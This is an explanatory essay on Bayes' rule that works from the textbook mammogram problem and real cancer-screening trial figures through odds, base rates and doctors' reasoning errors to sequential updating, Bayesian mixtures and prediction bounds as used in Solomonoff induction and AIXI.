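# Bayes' rule as a way of weighting hypotheses: from a cancer test to prediction and planning in an unknown environment

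## What does a positive cancer test tell you?

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability theory for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Someone who is unsure which of several hypotheses is true starts by giving each a weight. After an observation, she multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to sum to one. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an English Presbyterian minister who left an essay on it among his papers. His friend Richard Price edited the essay, John Canton read it to the Royal Society in December 1763, and Pierre-Simon Laplace found the same result independently in 1774.

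Doctors use Bayes' rule to interpret tests, and Alan Turing's group at Bletchley Park used it against wartime ciphers. It is also the basis of a mathematical theory of learning and action. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff applied it to predicting binary sequences, using a set of hypotheses that covers every sequence with a computable probability distribution. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to define AIXI, an idealised agent that must act in an unknown environment. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which Hutter supervised, Shane Legg goes from Bayes' rule to AIXI in a single chapter. Interpreting a single medical test involves the same weighting of hypotheses.

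### One patient, two hypotheses

The usual example is a mammogram, an X-ray test for breast cancer. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians use mammograms to decide whether to biopsy a breast mass. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, adapted the problem to routine screening. In their version, now the textbook one, 1% of women aged forty who take part in screening have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of the women without it. If one of these women tests positive, how probable is it that she has cancer?

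This woman either has a tumour or does not, so "probable" here describes a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident a person with this information should be. Many people learn instead that the probability of an event is the share of trials in which it happens in the long run. The two definitions give the same numbers for a screening programme with thousands of women, but the long-run definition does not suit a one-off event such as a horse race. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that a bookmaker who offers 3:1 on a horse is not reporting that it won a quarter of its earlier races, and that no set of past races matches this one in track, weather and the age of the horse. They prefer degrees of belief for anything that has to learn about its surroundings. The drawback is that two people can reasonably hold different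 probabilities for the same thing. In their example, Fred and Scott lose money at a roulette table where the ball lands on 0 suspiciously often. Fred blames bad luck, while Scott, who has heard rumours of corruption among the staff, suspects foul play.

The two hypotheses are that the woman has cancer and that she is healthy, meaning only that she has no breast cancer. Before the test, each has a *prior weight*, 0.01 for cancer and 0.99 for healthy. Each also gives a probability to the positive result, 0.80 under cancer and 0.096 under healthy, which statisticians call the *likelihood*. The term is easy to misread, because "the likelihood of cancer" sounds like the chance that the woman has cancer, but in statistics it means the chance of the evidence if she has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the terminology "unfortunate, but now unavoidable".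 The likelihoods of different hypotheses need not sum to one, but the probabilities that a single hypothesis gives to a positive and a negative result must. Under cancer, these are 0.80 and 0.20. The woman wants to know the *posterior weight* of cancer, which is its probability given the test result.

Counting gets there without a formula. Send 10,000 women through the screening, and on average they divide like this:

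| | Positive | Negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

The woman is one of the 1,030 in the "positive" column. Of these, 80 have cancer, so her chance of having it is 80/1,030, or 7.8%. Many doctors wrongly put it near 80%. The chance is much lower because about 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer test positive (9.6%), compared with 80 of the 100 women who have it.

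Gigerenzer and Hoffrage use the example of an old physician in a society without writing to show why counts are easier to work with than percentages. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 showed a symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to work out the chance that he has the disease, which is 8/(8 + 95), again 7.8%. She doesn't need to remember how rare the disease is, because her counts already reflect it. The percentages of sick and healthy people who show the symptom don't, so a formula has to include the rarity separately.

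### Deriving the rule

The formula starts from *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. For a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $E$ with $P(E) > 0$, the definition is

$$P(h \mid E) = \frac{P(h \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}.$$

In the table, the probability of $h$ given $E$ is the share of cases with $E$ in which $h$ is also true. Swapping $h$ and $E$ can change the probability a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with American deaths in the year 2000. Of 16.6 million people aged 75 or over, about 1.36 million died, so the probability of dying given old age was 8%. Deaths at all ages came to 2.4 million, and the same 1.36 million were 57% of them, so the probability of old age given death was 57%.

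Bayes' rule leads from one of these quantities to the other. Swap $h$ and $E$ in the definition, multiply out, and you get $P(h \text{ and } E) = P(h)\,P(E \mid h)$. (The share of women who have cancer *and* test positive is the share who have cancer, times the share of those who test positive.) That takes care of the numerator. For the denominator, suppose that exactly one of the hypotheses $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ is true. Then $E$ can come about together with $h_1$, or together with $h_2$, and so on, with no overlap, and $P(E)$ is the sum over all these ways. So for any hypothesis $h_k$ on the list,

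$$P(h_k \mid E) = \frac{P(h_k)\,P(E \mid h_k)}{\sum_i P(h_i)\,P(E \mid h_i)}.$$

Legg gives the same derivation for any countable set of hypotheses, and notes that an integral replaces the sum when the set is uncountable. For the woman with the positive mammogram,

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.096} = \frac{0.008}{0.10304} \approx 0.078.$$

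Dividing by the denominator scales the two products, 0.008 and 0.09504, up to 0.078 and 0.922, which sum to one. Because the denominator is the same for every hypothesis, this doesn't change their relative weights. The denominator, 10.3%, is also the probability of a positive result for a woman whose health is still unknown. It is the average of the two likelihoods, each weighted by the prior of its hypothesis. A hypothesis gains weight if its likelihood is above this average and loses weight if it is below.

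With three hypotheses this has a slightly surprising consequence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, imagines a bathtub full of coins. Half are fair, a third come up heads 25% of the time, and the remaining sixth come up heads 75% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, throws it once and gets heads. The products of prior weight and likelihood are

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac{6}{24}, \qquad \tfrac13 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac{2}{24}, \qquad \tfrac16 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac{3}{24},$$

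which sum to 11/24, so the posterior weights are 6/11, 2/11 and 3/11. The weight of "fair" has gone up from 50% to 55%, even though another hypothesis gave heads a much higher probability. A fair coin only had to beat the average, and the average was 11/24, about 46%.

All of this is algebra about probabilities that someone holds at one moment. The claim that she should adopt $P(h \mid E)$ as her new belief once $E$ has happened is a further assumption, as the encyclopedia's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* notes, and it needs its own defence.

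### Odds and the strength of evidence

Odds make the arithmetic shorter. The odds on cancer are its probability divided by the probability of being healthy, here 0.01 to 0.99, or 1:99. Write out Bayes' rule once for cancer and once for healthy, divide one by the other, and $P(E)$ cancels:

$$\frac{P(\text{cancer} \mid E)}{P(\text{healthy} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{cancer})}{P(\text{healthy})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{cancer})}{P(E \mid \text{healthy})}.$$

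Posterior odds are prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. For a positive mammogram the ratio is 0.80/0.096 = 8.33, or 25:3. The odds of cancer rise from 1:99 to 25:297, which is a probability of 25/(25 + 297), or 7.8%.

In this equation, the evidence affects the odds only through the ratio. *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, compares the mammogram with a weaker test that is positive for 8% of women with cancer and 0.96% of women without. Among 10,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without would test positive on the weaker test. Each number is a tenth of the mammogram's, so the proportion of positives who have cancer is the same, and a positive result from either test supports the same conclusion. A high detection rate by itself does not make a positive result informative. If a test were positive for 80% of women with cancer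 and 80% of women without, the ratio would be one and a positive result would not change the odds.

The feeble test is still worse than the mammogram, because a negative result from it barely lowers the probability of cancer. The likelihood ratio for a negative mammogram is 0.20/0.904, about 0.22. That takes the odds from 1:99 to about 1:447 and the probability of cancer from 1% to 0.22%, which agrees with the 20 women out of 8,970 in the table. For the feeble test the ratio is 0.92/0.9904, about 0.93, so a negative result takes the probability only from 1% to 0.93%.

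If a positive result raises the weight of cancer, a negative result has to lower it. Average the two posterior weights according to how often each result occurs, and the prior weight comes back:

$$0.10304 \times 0.0776 + 0.89696 \times 0.0022 \approx 0.01.$$

So nobody can consistently count both an observation and its absence as support for the same hypothesis. Yudkowsky gives an example of this mistake from a book by Robyn Dawes. In February 1942, Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of subversive activity among Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". However probable that lack of activity would be if saboteurs were conspiring, it is more probable if there is no conspiracy. The likelihood ratio for a conspiracy is therefore below one, so Warren should have become less suspicious.

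Two doctors who disagree about how common cancer is can both accept the factor of 8.33. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the biostatistician Richard Royall, who argues that scientific evidence should consist of likelihood ratios alone, because likelihoods are better known and less personal than prior weights. That is a reasonable rule for reporting an experiment, but the patient wants to know how likely cancer is, and answering that requires multiplying 8.33 by the prior odds.

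The claim that the ratio does not depend on the prior weights holds only when both hypotheses give the evidence a definite probability, and such cases are relatively rare, according to the encyclopedia. In the bathtub example, the comparison of "fair" with "not fair" doesn't meet this condition. The coins that are not fair are of two kinds, and the probability they give to heads, 5/12, depends on one kind being twice as common as the other. A different proportion would give a different ratio. The 9.6% for healthy women is presumably a similar average, over women whose healthy tissue differs in how easily a radiologist can mistake it for a tumour.

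### The same result at other base rates

Now keep the mammogram as it is and change the group from which the woman comes. The share of a group that has the disease is its *base rate*, and it supplies the prior weight. (Real tests do not guarantee that the error rates stay the same from group to group, but suppose they do.)

| Base rate | Prior odds | Cancer after a positive result | Cancer after a negative result |
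| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1:9,999 | 0.083% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 1:99 | 7.8% | 0.22% |
| 20% | 1:4 | 68% | 5.2% |

The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 8.33 in every row. In the first group, a woman who tests positive has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of having cancer, because testing a million women from this group would give 80 true positives and about 96,000 false ones. In the last group, a positive result makes cancer more likely than not. This happens when the prior odds are above 3:25, a base rate of about 11%. A woman from the 20% group who tests *negative* is still five times as likely to have cancer as an untested woman from the 1% group.

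When a disease is rare, a positive result can leave the chance of disease low even if the test is more accurate. *Bayes' rule*, by alexei and Yudkowsky, uses the example of a cancer that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. The likelihood ratio is 99, but a positive result means only a 1 in 102 chance of cancer. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a condition that affects 1 person in 15,000 and an eye feature ten times as common among people with the condition. The odds that someone with the feature has the condition are only about 1 to 1,500.

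Such results can still be strong evidence. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* distinguishes how much a result changes the probability of a hypothesis from how probable the hypothesis is afterward. In its example, Joe comes from a population in which 3% use heroin, and he fails a drug test that correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. His probability of being a user rises from 3% to 22.7%, more than sevenfold, so the test result is strong evidence in the sense that it changes the probability a lot. The total evidence that Joe uses heroin, which includes the base rate, is still weak, and he is probably not a user. People who mistake a large increase in probability for a high final probability commit what psychologists call the base rate fallacy.

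### From a diagnosis to an environment

Bayes' rule can weigh any hypotheses about what produces the observations, provided each one gives every possible observation a probability. All the calculation needed from the hypothesis "she has cancer" was a prior weight and the probabilities of the two possible results, 0.80 and 0.20. The biology of tumours mattered only because it determined those numbers. In Legg's general version of the problem, an unknown process generates data, such as the tracks of particles in a gas chamber or the price of a stock, and someone with a set of hypotheses about the process has to find out which of them describe it well.

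Rathmanner and Hutter use the words "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" interchangeably for such accounts. For an agent that acts as well as watches, an *environment* gives a probability to each observation and reward after any history of the agent's actions and what followed them. A chess opponent is part of such an environment, since the opponent's replies depend on the agent's moves. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1% to the hypothesis that its opponent is reckless and 99% to the hypothesis that the opponent is cautious. A reckless player would answer the agent's last move with a sacrifice 80% of the time, and a cautious one 9.6% of the time. If the opponent then sacrifices a knight, the weight of "reckless" rises to 7.8%.

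## How does the rule fare with real tests and real doctors?

The 7.8% chance of cancer after a positive mammogram comes from rounded textbook numbers. NHS-Galleri, an English trial whose results appeared in September 2026, provides measured numbers for the same calculation. It studied a blood test called Galleri, which looks for DNA from tumours of many types. About 71,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 were to have the test three times, a year apart. Another 71,000 gave blood that the researchers stored without testing.

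### A blood test for many cancers

Over the three rounds 0.91% of the tests were positive, according to Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*. The test was positive for 30.7% of the people with cancer and 0.45% of the people without. ("With cancer" means that a doctor diagnosed one within 12 months of the blood sample.)

The base rate follows from these three figures. Call it $b$. Some positives come from people with cancer and the rest from people without, so

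$$0.0091 = 0.307\,b + 0.0045\,(1-b), \qquad b = \frac{0.0046}{0.3025} \approx 0.015.$$

About 1.5% of those tested had cancer, so the prior odds were roughly 1:65. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.307/0.0045, or about 68. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 68:65, a probability of 51%. In the trial, 937 of the 1,801 positive results came from people with cancer, which is 52.0%. The difference is due to rounding, since the full counts give a likelihood ratio of 69.0 and a posterior probability of 52.0%.

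This agreement is not evidence for Bayes' rule, because all the numbers come from one table of counts and the rule only calculates some cells of the table from others. The calculation does show why a positive result is so convincing even though the test misses more than two thirds of cancers: the test hardly ever gives a false alarm. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.70, so it lowers the probability of cancer only from 1.5% to 1.1%.

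The trial did not meet its main goal, which was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed late, at stage III or IV. For the 12 types of cancer chosen in advance, Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, count 706 people with late diagnoses in the tested group and 688 in the control group. They had projected a fall of about 20%. The rate of stage IV cancers was 14% lower in the tested group, but an increase in stage III cancers offset this. An editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III…*, gives "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test is ready for population-wide screening. These results don't change the 52%, because a positive result can be correct and still do the patient no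 good, for instance if her cancer has already spread.

### Mammograms in America and Sweden

In real American mammograms, the chance that a positive result means cancer is close to the textbook figure. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) covers 458,175 screening examinations with 3D mammography from 2011 to 2018. Cancer was present in 0.66% of them, and 6.9% of the positive results turned out to be cancer. The real test is somewhat more accurate than the textbook one, but the disease is rarer, and the two differences nearly cancel.

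In Sweden a positive mammogram is a good deal more likely to mean cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 105,934 women. In the control group, where radiologists did the standard reading, the mammogram was positive for 73.8% of women with cancer and 1.5% of women without. In interim results from the same trial, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 2.0% of women were called back and 5.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women. So about one in four of the women called back had cancer.

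| Test | Base rate | Positive, if cancer | Positive, if no cancer | Likelihood ratio | Cancer among positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook mammogram | 1% | 80% | 9.6% | 8.3 | 7.8% |
| US 3D mammogram | 0.66% | 87.4% | 7.8% | 11 | 6.9% |
| Swedish mammogram | about 0.7% | 73.8% | 1.5% | 49 | about 25% |
| Galleri | 1.5% | 30.7% | 0.45% | 69 | 52% |

The base rates in the two countries are almost the same, so the gap between 6.9% and 25% has to come from the likelihoods. American radiologists called back 8.3% of women, four times the Swedish share. Radiologists have to decide how suspicious a shadow on a mammogram must look before it counts as positive. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more cancers.

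Part of the difference in the "if cancer" column, though, comes from how long each study keeps counting missed cancers. The American study counts a cancer as missed if it comes to light within 12 months of a clear mammogram, while the Swedish trial allows up to two years. A British study of Google's AI mammogram reader, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed women for 39 months, and by that standard the first human reader caught only 43.7% of cancers. Cancer that shows itself within one year and cancer that shows itself within three are different hypotheses, so "she has cancer" has to be defined before anyone can state a likelihood.

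### Why the error rates move

The previous section varied the base rate and held the test's error rates fixed, as lessons on Bayes' rule usually do. The tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls the two rates "inherently stable", though it notes in parentheses that they can vary in practice. They vary because each is an average over the people tested. Over the three rounds, Galleri caught 32 of 36 liver and bile duct cancers and 4 of 157 melanomas. In a population with more liver cancer and less melanoma, the same test would catch a larger share of all cancers.

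Something like this happened within the trial itself. The test caught 37.2% of cancers in the first round but only 26.7% in the third. The number it missed hardly changed (708, then 704), but the number it caught fell from 419 to 257. Neal and colleagues explain that the first round included existing, undetected cancers, while the cancers left for later rounds were newer or had already been missed by the test. Applying Bayes' rule to the third round with the correct base rate of 1.54%, but with the first round's likelihood ratio of 84.9, would have predicted cancer in 57% of the positives. The true figure was 45.8%. The arithmetic is correct, but the likelihood ratio was measured two years earlier and no longer applied, even though most of the people tested were the same.

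False alarms move too. They rose from 0.18% among participants in their fifties to 0.76% among those in their seventies, for reasons that remain unclear. Cancer is more common at the older age, so with fixed error rates a positive result should be more trustworthy there. It wasn't: about half the positives were cancer in both groups, because false alarms had grown about as fast as true ones. (Some of the "false" alarms may not have been false. Of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round, 54 had a cancer diagnosis within the next two rounds, and in 44 of these cases the cancer was where the test had predicted.)

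Epidemiologists call this dependence on the group the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed error rates that varied with how common the disease was. In another of its examples, a positive result on an exercise test for coronary artery disease had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 in patients with high blood pressure and 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure. For a patient whose prior probability is 10%, the first ratio gives a posterior of 30% and the second gives 65%. A doctor who uses a single published ratio for this test may therefore be far off even if she reasons correctly.

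### What doctors estimate

Doctors also make reasoning mistakes. Eddy gave an informal sample of physicians a version of the mammogram problem with all the percentages supplied. The correct answer was between 7% and 8%, but about 95 out of 100 answered around 75%. When he asked how they got their answer, they usually said they had assumed that the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray was about the same as the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer.

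Psychologists call this error *confusion of the inverse*. They often discuss it together with *base-rate neglect*, the failure to consider how rare the disease is, but the two errors lead to different answers. A physician who confuses the inverse answers with the detection rate, 80%. One who uses both error rates correctly but forgets the base rate, in effect starting from even odds, gets 0.80/(0.80 + 0.096), or 89%. Eddy's physicians gave answers closer to 80%.

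His sample was informal and is more than forty years old, but *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan et al., 2021) found much the same in a survey of American clinicians. The 553 participants, mostly doctors, read short descriptions of patients and estimated the probability of disease before and after a test. After a positive screening mammogram, their median estimate was 50%, but the evidence supported 3% to 9%. After a negative one, it was 5%, when the true figure was below 0.05%.

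This survey gave no percentages, so participants had to rely on what they knew, and they overestimated the probability of disease *before* the test in all four scenarios. Bad arithmetic is therefore unlikely to be their only problem. With the American likelihood ratio of 11, a doctor who starts from 8% and updates perfectly will end up at 50%. Her mistake would be to overestimate how common cancer is among screened women by a factor of twelve.

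### Percentages or counts?

In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky concluded from other kinds of puzzles that man, in evaluating evidence, "is not Bayesian at all". On their account, people judge a hypothesis by how well the evidence resembles it, so cancer seems likely after a positive mammogram because such a result is typical of cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that the experimenters had posed their questions in a bad format. People and animals have always learned from cases they meet one at a time, they argued, and percentages are a recent invention, so people might reason well about cases and still fail with percentages.

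To test this, they gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems, including the mammogram, either as percentages or as *natural frequencies*, which are counts from a single group of people, like the old physician's 8 and 95 in the previous section. The students wrote down their reasoning as they worked. To rule out lucky guesses, an answer counted as Bayesian only if the number was right and the notes showed a valid way of reaching it. 16% of the answers were Bayesian with percentages, and 46% with natural frequencies.

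A second version of each problem needed less calculation. The cancer problem, for example, gave the percentage of all women who have cancer and test positive (0.8%) and the percentage of all women who test positive (10.3%), so one division was enough. Even so, only 28% of answers passed when the two quantities were given as percentages, against 50% when they were given as counts.

Doctors also do better with natural frequencies. In 1998 Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 German physicians four diagnostic problems each, two in percentages and two in natural frequencies. The physicians solved 10% of the problems in percentages and 46% of the others.

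Later experiments found an effect in the same direction, but with lower success rates. *Meta-analysis of the effect of natural frequencies on Bayesian reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) pooled 226 results from 35 articles. On average, 4% of participants solved a problem in percentages and 24% solved it in natural frequencies, so about three quarters still got it wrong with natural frequencies.

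Researchers still dispute why the counts help. One objection is that the counts already include the base rate, so the students, like the old physician, needed only one simple division. On this view the experiments gave people an easier problem, and their success at it is little evidence of whether they can apply Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage would agree that the computation is simpler and say this is central to their argument, since natural sampling produces the information in that form and a mind adapted to it never needed the longer formula.

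Other psychologists accept the benefit but doubt that frequencies are special. According to their *nested-sets* theory, people succeed when they can see that the women with cancer and a positive test are a subset of all the women with a positive test. Any presentation that makes this clear should therefore help. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez found in 2001 that people also do well when the problem is about one patient's "chances", such as 4 chances in 100, provided the numbers nest in the same way. McDowell and Jacobs found that diagrams and versions with less to calculate improved performance in both formats, which also fits the nested-sets theory better than the idea that people have a special talent for counts.

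These results show that people are capable of Bayesian reasoning, since a change of wording wouldn't help someone who lacked the ability. But the format can't fully explain why people fail. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found that many of the majority who failed even with counts had converted them back into percentages, presumably because they had learned probability that way at school, and then got stuck. For the clinicians in the 2021 survey, a better format would have helped only if it had included the base rate, which they didn't know.

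## How do weighted hypotheses learn and predict as observations arrive?

The participants in the Galleri trial were to take the same test three times, so a doctor could end up with three results for one patient. The doctor can apply Bayes' rule to each result in turn, using the posterior weights after one result as the prior weights for the next. Lindley (2000) wrote in *The philosophy of statistics*, "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior." He disliked the terms "prior" and "posterior" because they only make sense relative to particular data.

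Take the woman with the textbook mammogram again. A positive result raised her odds of cancer from 1:99 to 25:297. Suppose she has a second mammogram, it is also positive, and its likelihood ratio is again 25:3. Her odds are now 625:891, a probability of 41%. A doctor who had waited for both results and multiplied 1:99 by 25:3 twice would have got the same answer. In general, for two observations,

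$$P(h \mid E_1, E_2) = \frac{P(h)\,P(E_1 \mid h)}{P(E_1)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid h, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}.$$

The first fraction is the posterior weight after $E_1$, and the second updates it on $E_2$. The denominators only rescale the weights, so rescaling after every observation gives the same result as rescaling once at the end.

The likelihood $P(E_2 \mid h, E_1)$ depends on the first observation as well as the hypothesis. For the second mammogram, the likelihood under "healthy" is the chance of a positive result for a healthy woman *who has already tested positive*. If a harmless cyst caused the first false alarm, it may well cause another. The second likelihood ratio is then much closer to one, and 41% is too high. Bayes' rule allows observations to depend on each other, but each hypothesis must give the next observation a probability that takes all the earlier ones into account.

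The order of the results doesn't matter either. People don't always reason this way. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) had participants guess which of two states was true from four signals, each of which was right 60% of the time for some participants and 80% for others. Starting from even odds, three 80% signals for one state and one against it should give that state a probability of 94%, wherever the opposing signal comes. Between a quarter and a third of participants overreacted when it came last, giving answers 25 to 57 percentage points lower.

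Violations of a second property were more widespread. Once someone has a posterior, it should not matter how she arrived at it. Yet participants responded differently to the same signal, from the same starting probability, depending on whether they had worked out that probability themselves or the experimenter had supplied it. A Bayesian can forget the evidence for and against each hypothesis once she has the current weights. (She may still need the history to work out what a hypothesis predicts next. Someone who knows the order of a deck of cards has to remember how many have gone.)

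### Four heads in a row

Legg uses a coin to show how the weights change. It is either fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and each hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/3. Someone tosses it four times and gets four heads. The two-headed coin gives this result a probability of 1, the fair coin 1/16 and the two-tailed coin 0. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 1/3, 1/48 and 0, which sum to 17/48, so the posterior weights are 16/17, 1/17 and 0. Going one toss at a time leads to the same place:

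| Heads so far | Two-headed | Fair | Two-tailed | Next toss is heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 9/10 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 17/18 |
| 4 | 16/17 | 1/17 | 0 | 33/34 |

The last column is the average of the three hypotheses' predictions under their current weights. After four heads it is $\tfrac{16}{17} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{17} \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac{33}{34}$.

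There is another way to get this number, which turns out to be more useful for proofs. Write $\nu$ for a hypothesis, $w_\nu$ for its prior weight and $\nu(x)$ for the probability it gives to a sequence of observations that begins with $x$. The *mixture* is the weighted average

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x).$$

For four heads this is 17/48, and for five heads it is 33/96. The probability of a fifth head after four is the second number divided by the first, which is again 33/34. The two methods always agree, because for any next observation $a$,

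$$\xi(a \mid x) = \frac{\xi(xa)}{\xi(x)} = \sum_\nu \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}\,\nu(a \mid x),$$

and the fraction inside the sum is the posterior weight of $\nu$.

The mixture is a single probability distribution over whole sequences. Its weights never change, and all the updating comes from conditioning it on the data. If we knew which of the three coins was being tossed, the tosses would be independent, and earlier results would carry no information about later ones. Under the mixture, a single head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 5/6, because it is evidence about which coin is being tossed.

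### Weights that stay at zero

In the table, the weight of the two-tailed coin falls to zero after the first head and stays there, because each new weight is a multiple of the old one. If the fifth toss comes up tails, the weight of the two-headed coin also falls to zero, the fair coin has a weight of 1, and no further result can change the weights. Even if the next thousand tosses all came up heads, the predicted probability of heads on the toss after that would still be 1/2. Anyone watching would suspect that somebody had swapped the coin or misread the one tail, but neither possibility is among the hypotheses.

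One remedy is to use hypotheses that don't completely rule out any outcome. If the person reading the coin misreads one toss in a thousand, a two-headed coin has a 0.001 probability of being read as "tails". After four heads and a tail, the two-headed hypothesis then has a weight of 3% instead of zero, and after five more heads it is about as probable as the fair coin.

A hypothesis that *starts* at zero stays at zero, whatever probabilities it gives to the data. Statisticians therefore advise against prior weights of exactly 0 or 1 for anything that logic alone doesn't settle. Lindley calls this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

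If every hypothesis gave zero probability to what happened, then $\xi(x)$ is zero, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that individual hypotheses in a mixture can be eliminated this way without causing a problem, provided at least one remains.

### The cost of not knowing which hypothesis is best

To measure how much worse the mixture predicts than someone who used the best hypothesis from the start, we need a way to score forecasts. Under *log loss*, a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what then happened loses $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is one bit for $p = 1/2$, two bits for $p = 1/4$, zero for $p = 1$, and infinite for $p = 0$. Log loss is convenient because the probabilities of successive observations multiply to the probability of the whole sequence $x$, so the losses add up to $-\log_2 \xi(x)$ for the mixture and $-\log_2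 \nu(x)$ for any hypothesis $\nu$.

The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\, \nu(x).$$

This property is called *dominance*. Take logarithms, and the mixture's total extra loss compared with $\nu$ is

$$\log_2 \frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\nu}.$$

A hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is. Sterkenburg stresses that this is true of *every* sequence. The proof does not require any of the hypotheses to be true, or even the data to be random.

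Suppose Legg's coin is fair but happens to land heads ten times in a row and then tails. After the ten heads, the mixture gives tails a probability of only 1/2,050, so it loses 11 bits on that toss. But it lost only 1.6 bits on the ten heads, while the fair-coin hypothesis lost 10. Over all eleven tosses, the mixture loses 12.6 bits and the fair-coin hypothesis loses 11. The difference is 1.58 bits, or $\log_2 3$, exactly the maximum for a hypothesis with a weight of 1/3.

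The bound also means that large sets of hypotheses are surprisingly cheap. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them, and with a million it loses at most 20. Rathmanner and Hutter advise choosing the smallest model class that contains the truth, because every superfluous hypothesis takes weight from the others. That matters for short sequences, but doubling the number of hypotheses costs only one bit. An infinite list can't have equal weights, though it can have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in which case the tenth hypothesis costs 10 bits. (Which hypotheses should come early on the list is a separate question.)

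When a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, there are too many hypotheses to list. Each exact bias has a weight of zero, so dominance gives no useful bound. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, instead compares the mixture with a small range of biases around the true one. After $n$ tosses, the data can typically determine the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the relevant range and its weight shrink as $n$ grows. The expected extra loss grows by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles, or roughly 10 bits over the first million tosses. The total no longer has an upper limit, but the average per toss still goes to zero.

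Most people who use forecasts care about money or mistakes rather than bits. Hutter also bounds these losses, assuming that one of the hypotheses is true. Suppose each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and compare someone who acts on the mixture with someone who knows the true hypothesis. The square root of the mixture user's total expected loss exceeds the square root of the informed person's by at most $\sqrt{2 \ln (1/w)}$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For a weight of 1/1024, that is about 3.7. If the informed person expects to lose 100, the mixture user expects to lose at most about 188. If the informed person expects to lose 10,000, the limit is about 10,760, so the relative disadvantage shrinks as losses grow.

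### Good predictions from an unidentified truth

Suppose that one hypothesis in a countable model class generates the data and has a positive prior weight $w$. The *Bayesian consistency* theorem says that, with probability one, the mixture's probabilities for the next observation converge to the true ones. Sterkenburg derives the theorem from a result that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, but most of the argument follows from the bound on log loss. Whenever the mixture's probabilities differ from the true ones, it loses more on average than the true hypothesis does. These average extra losses can't add up to more than $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, so the mixture can't keep making errors of the same size forever.

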